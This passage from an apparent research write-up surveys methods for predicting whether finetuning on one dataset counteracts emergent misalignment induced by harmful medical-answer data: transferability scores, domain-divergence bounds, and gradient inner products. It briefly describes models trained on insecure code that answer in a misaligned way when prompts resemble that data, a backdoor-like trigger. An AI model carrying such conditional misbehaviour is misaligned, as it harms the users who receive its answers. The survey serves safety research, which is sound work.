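The H-score had no significant correlation with performance in 11 of Nguyen and colleagues' 23 settings. All 11 used a network with 512 features and target datasets of at most a few hundred examples. A possible explanation is that estimates of the covariance matrices become unreliable when features greatly outnumber examples. *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (Claßen, Sourget and colleagues, 2026) attributes this explanation to *Newer Is Not Always Better* (Ibrahim, Ponomareva and Mazumder, 2021). Ibrahim and colleagues address the problem by shrinking the covariance estimate towards a simpler one. The problem would matter here too, since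 a language model's hidden state has thousands of dimensions and dataset A has only several thousand examples.

Even which score is best depends on the experimental setup. Agostinelli and colleagues built 715,000 experiments by varying the pool of source models, the target dataset and the measure of success. For choosing a source dataset for image segmentation, LogME was the best of five scores in 56% of experiments, and NLEEP, a variant of LEEP, was best in 4%. For choosing a network architecture for image classification, NLEEP was best in 73% and LogME in 17%. The target dataset mattered most of the factors they varied. In the segmentation experiments, when only the target changed, the two rankings of the scores had an average rank correlation of 0.23.

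Researchers in language processing adopted these methods later, mainly to choose among encoders, which are models such as BERT that represent text but don't generate it. Bassignana, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence > Intuition*, used LogME to rank seven encoders on ten tasks, including topic classification and named entity recognition. The ranking correlated positively with final performance in 30 of 32 setups. In 20 of the 32, the weighted rank correlation was above 0.41, meaning the higher-ranked of two encoders is the better choice about 71% of the time or more. The paper's conclusion gives 71% as an overall figure, but the other 12 setups did not reach it. Twelve practitioners who ranked the same encoders by judgment were less consistent, and their rankings correlated negatively with performance three times as often as LogME's. LEEP did poorly in preliminary tests.

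LogME's correlations were generally weaker when Bassignana and colleagues finetuned the whole encoder instead of only the classifier on top. They attribute this to finetuning changing the representations, since LogME uses the ones from before finetuning. This limitation matters for predicting counteraction because emergent misalignment is a change that finetuning produces in the model.

*How to Determine the Most Powerful Pre-trained Language Model* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 14 methods on eight tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. The average rank correlation was 0.62 for LogME, 0.57 for the H-score, 0.60 for the H-score with Ibrahim and colleagues' correction, and 0.39 for NLEEP. These correlations are useful given that the methods took only about ten to forty seconds of computation per task, not counting the time to encode the texts. But each ranking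 covered only six small models, all from the BERT family, and LogME's correlation was 0.34 on single-sentence tasks and 0.74 on inference tasks. Bai and colleagues listed text generation as an open problem, and Ding and colleagues wrote soon afterwards that the transferability of large foundation models remained unexplored.

More recent tests on other kinds of data have been just as uneven. *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* (2025) reports a rank correlation of about 0.83 between LogME and accuracy on two sets of surgical videos, while TransRate had a slightly negative correlation. On medical images, Claßen and colleagues found that all seven scores they tested agreed poorly with finetuning results. They also drew five random subsets of a breast ultrasound dataset, each with 5% of its 546 training images. LogME ranked a model trained on blood cells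 as the best source for four subsets and the worst for the fifth. The finetuning results were also unstable, with the same model coming third, sixth or tenth depending on the version of the dataset. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from noise in the finetuning results, which no score could have predicted.

In *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024) argued, without testing it, that scores designed for a fixed set of labels don't suit the open-ended text that generative language models produce. They instead finetuned each of 30 models on a small part of the data, then on half of that, then on a quarter, and so on. They fitted a straight line to the log of the loss against the log of the dataset size, left out the smallest subsets once these departed from the line, and extended the line to the size of the full dataset.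 With at most 1/512 of the data, the predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual results on instruction following, 0.62 on translation and 0.91 on summarisation. The models' performance before finetuning, one of the simplest transferability estimates, had correlations of −0.11, 0.07 and −0.49.

### Adapting a score to counteraction

The need for class labels is fairly easy to get around by treating each token of a response as a label and the hidden state from which the model predicts it as its features. Similarly, *Topology-Driven Transferability Estimation for 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) describes LogME and LEEP computed on thousands of labelled points per scan, and *Estimating Time Series Foundation Model Transferability via In-Context Learning* (2025) averages LogME over the token embeddings of a forecast. Text is harder because one prompt can have many acceptable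 responses, as Bai et al. and Lin et al. both note. Most tokens in a medical answer are also ordinary English that correct and incorrect answers share, so the score could mostly reflect fluency.

Using tokens as labels also helps with reversed labels. Two language models with the same vocabulary don't need a mapping from source labels to target labels, so LEEP's second step is unnecessary. Without it, the score is the average log probability that the source model gives to the target's actual tokens, which is the negative of the training loss per token. If a model trained on B answers "yes" wherever A's responses have "no", LEEP with the mapping could give a perfect score, while the plain log probability would be very low.

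The scores also have no zero point separating help from harm. Claßen and colleagues note that current scores assume a source always helps, although on three of eight targets, models trained only on the target did slightly better than all of their transferred models. Subtracting a baseline can supply a zero, but only some baselines would separate help from harm. Tran and colleagues estimate how hard a task is by transferring from a trivial task in which every input has the same label. NCE can never fall below that baseline, because knowing the source label can't make the target label more uncertain on average. LEEP can't fall below it either, and its floor in the email example is −0.69. Subtracting this baseline would therefore make every source appear helpful or neutral.

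A comparison with the same network before source training can come out negative. *A Multi-Stage Attentive Transfer Learning Framework for Improving COVID-19 Diagnosis* (2021) computes LEEP for a network with and without pretraining on the source and uses the difference. For counteraction, the closest equivalent to the filler control would be a model finetuned on filler:

$$S(B \to A) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t} \left[ \log P_{B}(y_t) - \log P_{\text{filler}}(y_t) \right]$$

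The sum covers all $N$ response tokens in A, each given its prompt and the tokens before it. A negative value means that training on B makes A's responses less likely than training on filler does. Scoring all 78 pairs of 13 datasets would take 13 finetuning runs plus one on filler, compared with at least 78 runs if each pair were trained separately. A negative value doesn't by itself predict that B will counteract A, because making A's responses less likely also raises A's initial loss. The higher loss may produce larger training steps, which could cancel B's effect.

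Dataset A is also an imperfect target because its labels are medical answers, while the harm to be predicted appears in answers about other subjects. A third dataset of malicious answers to general questions could serve as the target instead, with A and B each scored as a source. The score would then measure the trait more closely.

These scores still assess each source separately, but counteraction happens when two sources are trained together. In the invented example from the previous section, 2% of the base model's answers were misaligned. Suppose that finetuning on chat alone or filler alone leaves that rate at 2%. A score that perfectly predicted each dataset's own effect would then be zero for both, yet mixing A with chat gave a rate of 4%, and mixing A with filler gave 18%. No baseline or rescaling can recover that difference from two identical scores. Ding and colleagues describe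 versions of LEEP for several sources, but these combine the predictions of models trained separately.

Short training runs on the mixture itself would include this interaction, and Lin and colleagues' method could extrapolate from them. The compute savings would be modest for datasets of this size. The largest run would use an eighth of a 6,000-example mixture, or 750 examples, and each further run would use half as many as the one before, so together they would take up to a quarter of the compute of a full run. Testing all 78 pairs at five proportions with three seeds would then take the compute of up to about 290 full runs instead of 1,170. The method also predicts loss on held-out examples of the training task, so using it here would require showing that misalignment follows a similarly regular curve.

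## Bounding the effect of one dataset on another with domain divergence

The best-known domain divergence comes with a theorem that uses the distance between two datasets to bound a classifier's error. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved it in *A theory of learning from different domains* for cases where labelled data are plentiful in one domain, the source, and scarce or missing in another, the target. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on many users' email that must work for a new user. A domain here is a distribution of inputs plus a rule that labels each input 0 or 1, and error is the share of inputs that a classifier labels wrongly. To predict whether B counteracts A, we can again treat B as the source and A as the target.

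### The bound and its terms

For every classifier $h$ in a chosen class $\mathcal{H}$, such as all linear classifiers,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda$$

The source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is what training on the source tries to reduce. The HΔH-divergence depends only on the inputs:

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) = 2 \sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left| \Pr_S[h(x) \ne h'(x)] - \Pr_T[h(x) \ne h'(x)] \right|$$

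It is twice the largest change, between the two domains, in how often a pair of classifiers disagrees. If some pair disagrees on 5% of the source inputs and 35% of the target inputs, and no other pair has a larger gap, the divergence is 0.6. The last term, λ, is the combined error of the single classifier that does best on both domains:

$$\lambda = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \left[ \varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h) \right]$$

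With a source error of 0.10, a divergence of 0.6 and a λ of 0.04, the target error is at most 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.44. (With finite samples there is one more term, which shrinks as the samples grow.)

The proof compares $h$ with $h^*$, the classifier that achieves λ. On the target, the error of $h$ is at most the error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree. This disagreement rate exceeds the rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these three inequalities gives the bound.

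### Estimating the divergence with a classifier

Nobody can check every pair of classifiers, but there is a practical shortcut. Label every source input 0 and every target input 1, then train a classifier to tell them apart. If it mistakes a share $e_S$ of the source inputs for target inputs, and a share $e_T$ of the target inputs for source inputs, the estimate is

$$\hat d = 2\left[1 - (e_S + e_T)\right]$$

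This estimate, often called the proxy A-distance, is 0 for a classifier that can only guess, 1.6 for one that is wrong 10% of the time in each direction, and 2 for a perfect one. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that it is a lower bound on the HΔH-divergence. The theorem requires an upper bound, so inserting the estimate into the formula gives a useful index but no guarantee.

The estimate also depends on the class of classifiers. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes et al., 2019) points out that the divergence is zero for any two domains if the class contains only constant functions, and zero only for identical distributions if it contains every possible function. This is a problem for language models because their hidden states have so many dimensions that a linear classifier could probably separate almost any two finetuning datasets,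 if only by length or formatting. Error rates of 2% and 1% give divergences of 1.92 and 1.96, so most pairs of datasets would look about equally far apart. Measuring the classifier's errors on held-out examples would at least prevent it from separating the datasets by memorizing them.

### Mixing source and target data

Another theorem from Ben-David and colleagues is closer to finetuning on a mixture. The learner minimizes a weighted average of its errors on both datasets, with weight α on the target and 1 − α on the source. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on the target error varies with α as

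$$f(\alpha) = 2\sqrt{\frac{v}{m}}\,\sqrt{\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{1-\beta}} + 2(1-\alpha)\,G, \qquad G = \tfrac{1}{2} d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda$$

Here $m$ is the total number of examples and β is the share that come from the target. The VC dimension $v$ measures the flexibility of the class as the largest number of inputs it can label in every possible way. The part with the square roots is the error from limited data, and it is smallest when every example counts equally (α = β). The part with $G$ is the penalty for relying on data from another domain.

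With at least $v/G^2$ target examples, the bound is lowest at α = 1, which means ignoring the source. Ben-David and colleagues use $v$ = 1,601 and $G$ = 0.715, values close to those in their experiments, so the threshold is about 3,130 target examples. With 10,000 source examples, their formula gives the following weights.

| Target examples | Target's share of the data | Best weight on the target |
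|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% | 0.27 |
| 2,000 | 17% | 0.56 |
| 3,000 | 23% | 0.94 |
| 3,130 or more | 24% or more | 1 |

Past the threshold, adding even an unlimited amount of source data would make the guarantee worse. The actual error might still fall, since the guarantee is only an upper bound. The threshold's position is much less certain than its existence, because keeping the constants and logarithms would raise it more than a hundredfold. It also isn't clear what $v$ should be for a language model. If it were just the number of trainable parameters in the rank-32 correction to one weight matrix, which is 262,144, the threshold would be about 513,000 examples, far more than the several thousand in dataset A.

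Ben-David and colleagues tested the general pattern by training a linear classifier to label Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The target was clothing reviews, and the sources were reviews of books, DVDs, kitchenware and electronics. More distant sources led to higher error on clothing, and the α that minimized the approximate bound also gave low test error. But for books and DVDs, the divergence term alone was well above one half, the error rate of random guessing. The approximate bound leaves out λ, which is reasonable for this task because words like "great" and "waste" mean much the same in reviews of any product.

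### Other distances, and how well they predict

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares the average of each dataset after a kernel has mapped every example into a new space of features:

$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) = \left\lVert \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[\phi(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[\phi(x)] \right\rVert$$

If φ leaves the examples unchanged, this is the distance between centroids. It would be zero for the earlier pair of datasets, where one has examples at (2, 0) and (4, 2) and the other has two examples at (3, 1). A Gaussian kernel of width 1 gives 0.88 for the same pair, so it detects the difference in spread. The Wasserstein distance is the same kind of transport cost as OTDD from the previous section, but without the labels. *Help Me Help You* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2024) states a comparable error bound for the Wasserstein distance, which assumes that both domains have the same expected label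 for any given input. This assumption rules out conflict between the domains, so the bound has no λ.

In *Domain Divergences* (2020), Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues compared 12 divergences on language tasks. They trained DistilBERT, a small encoder, on one domain, tested it on another, and correlated each divergence with the drop in performance. Some of their results, from about 130 combinations of domains, are below.

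| Divergence | Part-of-speech tagging | Named entities | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A-distance | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| MMD with a Gaussian kernel | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence of word frequencies | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Cosine | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence here uses only word counts, yet it did about as well as the measures based on DistilBERT's representations, and better on sentiment. Any forecast from hidden states should therefore beat a word-count baseline. Cosine had almost no relation to the drop on two of the three tasks. Kashyap and colleagues calculated it from individual examples, so the result isn't direct evidence against the cosine between centroids, but it's a reason to test that measure before trusting it.

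Larger divergence goes with worse transfer outside language too. *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (2026) reports this for 552 ordered pairs of datasets used to predict how road users will move. In a test with 20 pairs, larger divergence also generally went with more forgetting of the source dataset during later finetuning. But neither this study nor the one by Kashyap and colleagues tested datasets that contradict each other. Road users in different datasets presumably follow similar rules, and Kashyap and colleagues explicitly assumed that the same input has the same correct label in every domain.

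### Identical prompts with opposite answers

Suppose a corrected dataset has the same health questions as dataset A, but with correct answers in place of the harmful ones. Let the label be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a correct one. The prompts are identical, so their divergence is zero under any measure. Any rule for choosing an answer from the prompt is right on one dataset exactly where it is wrong on the other, so its two errors add up to 1 and λ is 1. This is the highest value λ can have, because if a rule's combined error were above 1, reversing all its answers would bring it below 1. For a model with no error on the corrected dataset, the bound on its error on A is therefore 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, which is uninformative because no error rate can be higher than 1.

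Unrelated datasets can produce the same number. Suppose a classifier can always distinguish the prompts in A from ordinary chat, and a single model could give harmful medical answers and helpful chat answers without mistakes. The following values are idealized and assume that A is the target and the source error is zero.

| Source dataset | Half the divergence between prompts | λ | Bound on error |
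|---|---|---|---|
| More examples like those in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A's prompts with correct answers | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chat, with prompts unlike A's | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The prompt divergence can't distinguish more of the same harmful data from a direct correction of it, although the two should have opposite effects. Adding λ separates them, but then the correction gets the same bound as unrelated chat data. In Epifano's experiment, further training on corrected medical answers reduced misalignment much more than training on the same amount of chat data did. The data with the closest prompts counteracted the harm most, which is the reverse of the rule that closer data transfer better.

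λ is the only term in the bound that captures conflict between the datasets, and nobody can estimate it from inputs alone. Ben-David and colleagues note that estimating it requires enough labelled target data to make adaptation unnecessary. A team combining finetuning datasets does have labels for both, because each dataset includes responses. But the direct way to estimate λ is to train one model on both datasets and measure its errors on each, which is the training run the forecast was supposed to replace.

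Zhao and colleagues replace λ with a term that may be easier to approximate. It is the average disagreement between the two labelling rules, measured on whichever domain makes it smaller:

$$\min\left\{ \mathbb{E}_S\left[|f_S(x) - f_T(x)|\right],\; \mathbb{E}_T\left[|f_S(x) - f_T(x)|\right] \right\}$$

For A and its correction, this is also 1. We could approximate it by training one model on each dataset and testing it on the other, which takes one training run per dataset instead of one per pair. But for chat and medicine, this approximation depends on how a model trained only on chat answers medical questions, so it no longer separates the datasets' labels from the model's prior knowledge.

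λ also depends on the representation. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and have the label 1 above −1/2, while the target inputs lie between 1 and 2 and have the label 1 below 3/2. A classifier that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no errors on either, so λ is 0. Now shift the source up by 1 and the target down by 1. Both sets of inputs fill the interval from 0 to 1, the divergence is zero, and the labels are opposite everywhere, so λ is 1. Making the representations more alike created the conflict. Something similar seems to happen in practice. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes an earlier finding that the best joint error was much higher on features trained to align two domains than on those of an ordinary pretrained network.

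For finetuning, this means two datasets can disagree without counteracting each other if the model can tell which one a prompt resembles. For example, a model could learn to give harmful answers under one system prompt and correct answers under another. The models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on insecure code and chat seem to have learned something similar, since they stayed aligned on standard questions but gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the code data. A large divergence may therefore mean that both effects survive.

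### Why the bound doesn't predict the sign

Counteraction is the difference between two outcomes, and upper bounds on both don't determine it. Suppose a theorem guaranteed at most 50% misaligned answers after training on A with filler, and at most 30% after training on A with B. The actual rates could still be 10% with filler and 20% with B, in which case B would have made the harm worse. If a low bound guarantees that a model trained on B has low error on A's responses, B can't have taught it to answer A's prompts very differently. A high bound is compatible with B opposing A, supporting it or having no effect.

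A lower bound would be better evidence of conflict, and Zhao and colleagues proved one. It uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, the square root of the corresponding divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let $Y$ be the true labels and $Z$ the representations. Whenever the labels are at least as far apart as the representations,

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\left[ d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S, Z_T) \right]^2$$

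If a model represents both datasets in the same way, it must predict each label equally often in both, so some of its predictions must be wrong when the true proportions differ. For example, if 90% of the source labels and 10% of the target labels are 1, the distance between the label distributions is 0.73, and the model's error rates on the two datasets must add up to at least 0.27.

For A and its correction, every label is 1 in one dataset and 0 in the other, so the lower bound is 0.5. The true combined error is 1, but a bound above zero still indicates a conflict. This result depends on how we define the labels. If the labels are instead yes-or-no answers, and half of the correct answers are "yes", reversing every answer still leaves half of them "yes". The lower bound is then zero because the label proportions match, even though every answer conflicts. Zhao and colleagues note the same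 weakness in their shifted-interval example. The theorem also bounds only the sum of the errors, so it can't show which dataset's effect would survive in a mixture.

### Transfer in one direction

The HΔH-divergence, MMD and the Wasserstein distance are all symmetric, so they can't represent a case where one dataset helps another but not the reverse. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, proposed a measure that can. It uses the excess error $\mathcal{E}$, which is a classifier's error minus the lowest error that any classifier in the class achieves. The transfer exponent from source to target is the smallest ρ for which some constant $K$ satisfies

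$$K \cdot \mathcal{E}_S(h) \ge \mathcal{E}_T(h)^{\rho} \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}$$

A small exponent ρ means that doing well on the source guarantees doing well on the target. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) interprets $n^{1/\rho}$ as the number of target examples equivalent to $n$ source examples. Ignoring constants, 10,000 source examples count as 10,000 target examples if ρ is 1, but only 100 if ρ is 2.

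A variation on one of Hanneke and Kpotufe's examples shows the asymmetry. The inputs are numbers between −1 and 1, and the correct label changes at 0. Dataset Q has inputs spread evenly over this range, while dataset P has density $|x|$, so few of its inputs are near 0. A classifier that puts the change at 0.2 gets 10% of Q wrong but only 2% of P. Training on P can therefore leave errors that matter on Q, while a classifier that does well on Q always does at least as well on P. The exponent is 2 from P to Q and at most 1 from Q to P. Similarly, finetuning on data with many borderline cases could help with easy cases more than finetuning on easy cases helps with borderline ones.

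The exponent still can't represent harm. Hanneke and Kpotufe mostly assume that the same classifier is best on both datasets. If the best source classifier isn't also best on the target, the exponent is infinite, whether the labelling rules differ slightly or are exact opposites. The source data is then worth about one example, however much there is, and never a negative number. Hanneke and Kpotufe also give a version that allows different best classifiers by adding the best source classifier's error on the target, which is 1 when the two datasets give opposite answers.

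Their results describe the best that any learning method could achieve, and an ideal method can ignore a harmful source. Ordinary finetuning doesn't, because it averages losses over all examples. In *Help Me Help You*, Hanneke and Kpotufe show that pooling the data can be worse than using the better dataset alone, and that training on the source and then the target can cause negative transfer when the best predictors for the two differ.

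They also describe cases where two datasets together work much better than either alone. The source data might fit two rules equally well, one that works on the target and one that relies on a misleading feature. A little target data can then rule out the misleading rule. Dataset A may be similar, since its examples fit both "give bad medical advice" and "give bad advice about everything", and ordinary chat contradicts only the broader rule. This would explain how chat could protect against emergent misalignment even though its prompts are far from A's and λ is close to zero.

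### From class labels to generated text

The bounds above are mostly for classifiers with two labels, while a language model assigns probabilities to many possible responses. *Synergy over Discrepancy* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound for finetuning a language model on several domains. The model's average loss is at most its training loss plus terms for the size of the weight changes and the divergences between domains. The divergences use only the inputs, and the bound has no λ. If two datasets gave opposite answers to identical prompts, the conflict would appear in the training loss, which is unknown until the model has been trained, so the bound would give no warning beforehand.

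Ye and colleagues used domain divergence to decide which of four tasks to finetune on together, replacing the theoretical measure with one based on token frequencies. They combined it with a similarity score based on shared vocabulary and the cosine between mean embeddings. On Llama-2-7B, with two training stages, grouping the tasks this way gave an exact-match score of 64.8 on question answering, against 63.9 for random groups and 63.1 for training on all four tasks at once. In another test, on Llama-2-13B, the gain over the baseline shrank from 1.8 points for the most similar pair of tasks to 0.8 for the least similar group. These gains come from their whole training method. Distance may have predicted their size, but all eight were positive, so the test couldn't show whether distance identifies harmful combinations.

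The divergence in the identical-prompts example is zero because it compares only the prompts. We can instead compute it on the prompt and response together. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a network that estimates the Wasserstein distance between two domains by learning to score their prompt-response pairs differently. Applied to A and its correction, such a network could learn to distinguish harmful answers from correct ones, and the distance would no longer be zero.

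Comparing the two divergences is more informative than using either alone. *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (2015) notes that domains can differ in inputs, labelling or both, and that separate input and labelling distances can be combined when some target labels are available. If prompts alone give a divergence near 0 and prompts with responses give 1.8, the datasets must answer similar questions differently. The team could find this out before finetuning the model.

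However, answers can differ without conflicting. Rao and colleagues' safe financial answers were much longer than the risky ones, so a classifier could have separated them by length alone. A classifier could also separate two sets of correct answers if one were formal and the other chatty. Comparing answers of matched length and style would remove some of these false alarms. It wouldn't help with dataset A and ordinary chat, because their prompts also differ, so both divergences would be large whether the chat was helpful or malicious.

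## Finding the sign of the interaction from gradients

Unlike a distance, the inner product of two gradients can be negative. It is positive if the two datasets would change the weights in broadly similar directions, and negative if they would change them in opposing directions. Computing it takes one pass over each dataset at the same starting weights, with no training.

### The effect of a single step

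Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the loss on datasets A and B at the starting weights $\theta$. One step on A with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights to $\theta - \eta g_A$. For a small step, the change in B's loss is roughly its slope times the distance moved:

$$L_B(\theta - \eta g_A) - L_B(\theta) \approx -\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B$$

In the two-weight model from the first section, the gradients were (4, −2) on A and (−4, −2) on B, so their inner product is −16 + 4 = −12. With a learning rate of 0.1, a gradient step on A raises the loss on B by about 1.2. The cosine is −12/20 = −0.6. If both gradients were a thousand times shorter, the cosine would still be −0.6, but the change in B's loss would be a million times smaller.

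The rule is symmetric, so a step on B would also raise the loss on A by about 1.2. If transfer goes only one way, the cause must be something the rule leaves out, such as later steps or the difference between loss and behaviour.

We can also write a first-order version of the filler control. As with the transferability scores, let M be a set of malicious answers to general questions, and let F be the filler. After one step on a half-and-half mixture, the loss on M with B minus the loss on M with filler is

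$$L_M(A{+}B) - L_M(A{+}F) \approx \frac{\eta}{2}\,(g_F - g_B)\cdot g_M$$

A positive value means that B makes malicious answers less likely than filler does, which is counteraction. But A's gradient cancels out of the formula because, to first order, each dataset contributes separately. The forecast would therefore be the same if A were harmless. The transferability scores had the same defect. Here it arises because every gradient is computed at the starting weights, before training on A has changed them.

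### Similarity times error

The link between gradients and representations is clearest in the output layer. This layer multiplies the final hidden state $h$ by a weight matrix to get a score for each possible token, then converts the scores to probabilities $p$. Let $y$ be a vector with 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for one token is the error $e = p - y$ times the representation $h$. The inner product for two examples $a$ and $b$ therefore splits into two factors:

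$$g_a \cdot g_b = (h_a \cdot h_b)\,(e_a \cdot e_b)$$

Suppose the only possible answers are "yes" and "no" and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the correct answer is "yes", the error is (−0.5, 0.5), and if it is "no", the error is (0.5, −0.5). Let the representations of $a$ and $b$ be (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), with an inner product of 0.96. If both examples have the answer "yes", their errors have an inner product of 0.5, and a step on $a$ with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the loss on $b$ by 0.1 × 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.048. If $a$ has the answer "yes" and $b$ has the answer "no", the step raises the loss on $b$ by 0.048. If the representations were at right angles, the step would not change the loss on $b$, whatever the two answers were.

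So the similarity of the representations limits how strongly the examples interact, and as long as that similarity is positive, the errors determine the sign. With a full vocabulary, the second factor is

$$e_a \cdot e_b = [y_a = y_b] + p_a \cdot p_b - p_a(y_b) - p_b(y_a)$$

where the bracket is 1 if the correct tokens match and 0 otherwise, and $p_a(y_b)$ is the probability that the model gives $b$'s correct token in $a$'s context. Two different tokens conflict only if the model considers at least one of them plausible in the other's context. Opposite answers to the same medical question conflict strongly, while a word from a medical answer and a word from a recipe would usually have almost no interaction.

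Averaging a dataset's representations and errors separately, then multiplying the averages, can hide a conflict. Suppose A has two health questions with representations (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the answers "yes" and "no". A corrected dataset has the same questions with the answers swapped. Both datasets have the centroid (0.5, 0.5) and an average error of zero, because the errors for "yes" and "no" cancel. The product of the averages is therefore zero, which would predict no interaction. But the correction's gradient is exactly the reverse of A's, so their inner product is −0.25 and their cosine is −1. A second copy of A would have the same centroid and average error as the correction, but its inner product with A would be +0.25. Averaging the gradients instead avoids this problem, because each example's gradient already combines its representation with its own error.

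Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, used the same factorisation to explain why image classifiers lose an old skill while learning a new one. They treated everything below the output layer as frozen during the second task. The change in the model's scores on an old image is then a sum over the new images, each contributing its feature overlap with the old image times its error. Overlap is necessary for forgetting but not sufficient, since training again on identical data just continues the first task. Their experiments gave some support for the simplification of freezing the layers, since the lower layers changed little during the second task and resetting the highest layers to their earlier values recovered much of the lost accuracy.

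If errors matter as much as similarity, then similar texts won't reliably have similar gradients. Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025), in *GradientSpace*, tested this on Llama-2-7B with 500 pairs of sentences and found little correlation between the cosine of the embeddings and the cosine of the LoRA gradients. They then divided a mixture of finance, stories, code and mathematics into clusters and trained a separate adapter on each. Accuracy was 59.1% when they clustered by gradient and 53.3% when they clustered by embedding. The gradient clusters cut across subjects, and one of them combined programming terms with words about prices. (The gradient method used seven clusters and the embedding method five, so the comparison isn't entirely clean.)

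### Forgetting when one task follows another

For a linear model trained first on A and then on B, we can calculate the forgetting exactly. Suppose the model predicts $w \cdot x$ for an input $x$, and its weights $w$ start at zero. Task A has a single input $u_A$ and task B a single input $u_B$, both of length 1, with an angle θ between them. The tasks don't contradict each other, because one vector $w^*$, of length at most 1, gives the right answer on both.

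Training on A moves $w$ along $u_A$ until the error on A is zero. The remaining gap, $r = w^* - w$, is then perpendicular to $u_A$. Training on B closes the part of this gap that lies along $u_B$, which has length $|r| \sin\theta$. Moving that far along $u_B$ changes the prediction on A by $|r| \sin\theta \cos\theta$. Since A had no error before this, and $|r|$ is at most 1, the squared error on A is now at most

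$$\cos^2\theta\,\sin^2\theta$$

Forgetting is zero if the inputs are identical, because B leaves nothing to correct. It is also zero if they are at right angles, because moving along $u_B$ doesn't affect A. The maximum is 0.25, at 45 degrees. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, proved the general version for tasks with many inputs. Forgetting is zero for every possible labelling only if each principal angle between the tasks, meaning each angle between the spaces their inputs span, is 0 or 90 degrees. (They average the loss over both tasks, so their figures are half of these.)

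Repeating the tasks changes which angle gives the largest error. After $n$ rounds of A followed by B, the worst-case error on A is $(\cos^2\theta)^{2n-1}\sin^2\theta$. After ten rounds, this error peaks at 0.019, at an angle of about 13 degrees, and is about one millionth at 45 degrees. Evron and colleagues explain that similar tasks cause less forgetting at first but converge more slowly, because each round corrects only a small part of the remaining gap.

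The formula assumes that one rule of limited size fits both tasks, so λ in the divergence bound would be zero. To allow for conflict, let the correct value be 1 on A and $b$ on B, where $b$ is either 1 or −1. After training on A, the model predicts $\cos\theta$ on B. Training on B then changes the prediction on A by $(b - \cos\theta)\cos\theta$, which is again an error times a similarity. The squared errors on A are as follows.

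| Angle between inputs | B's correct value is 1 | B's correct value is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 4 |
| 20° | 0.003 | 3.3 |
| 45° | 0.04 | 1.5 |
| 60° | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |

When the two tasks have matching values, forgetting is small at every angle between their inputs and largest at 60 degrees. When the values are opposite, forgetting keeps growing as the inputs become more alike. Intermediate similarity is therefore worst only for compatible tasks.

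Ramasesh and colleagues found that forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity in image classifiers too, by blending the second task's images with the first task's in varying proportions. They also reduced forgetting by training a classifier with an extra class for unrelated images, which encouraged it to represent new images differently. The relevant similarity therefore depends on both the data and what the model has learned to tell apart.

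Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, varied the two kinds of similarity separately. In this linear model, hidden factors generate both the inputs and the correct outputs. Feature similarity $\rho_a$ is the correlation between the two tasks' mappings from factors to inputs, and readout similarity $\rho_b$ is the correlation between their mappings from factors to outputs. Transfer is how much learning task 1 improves performance on task 2, and retention is how much of the improvement on task 1 survives learning task 2:

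$$\text{transfer} = \rho_a(2\rho_b - \rho_a), \qquad \text{retention} = 1 - \rho_a^2(\rho_a^2 - 2\rho_a\rho_b + 1)$$

A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than the untrained model.

| Feature similarity | Readout similarity | Transfer | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.45 | −0.17 |

In the last row, the tasks are positively correlated in both respects, yet training on either one leaves the model worse at the other than no training at all. The model produces large outputs for inputs like those it was trained on, and most of those outputs point in the wrong direction for the new task.

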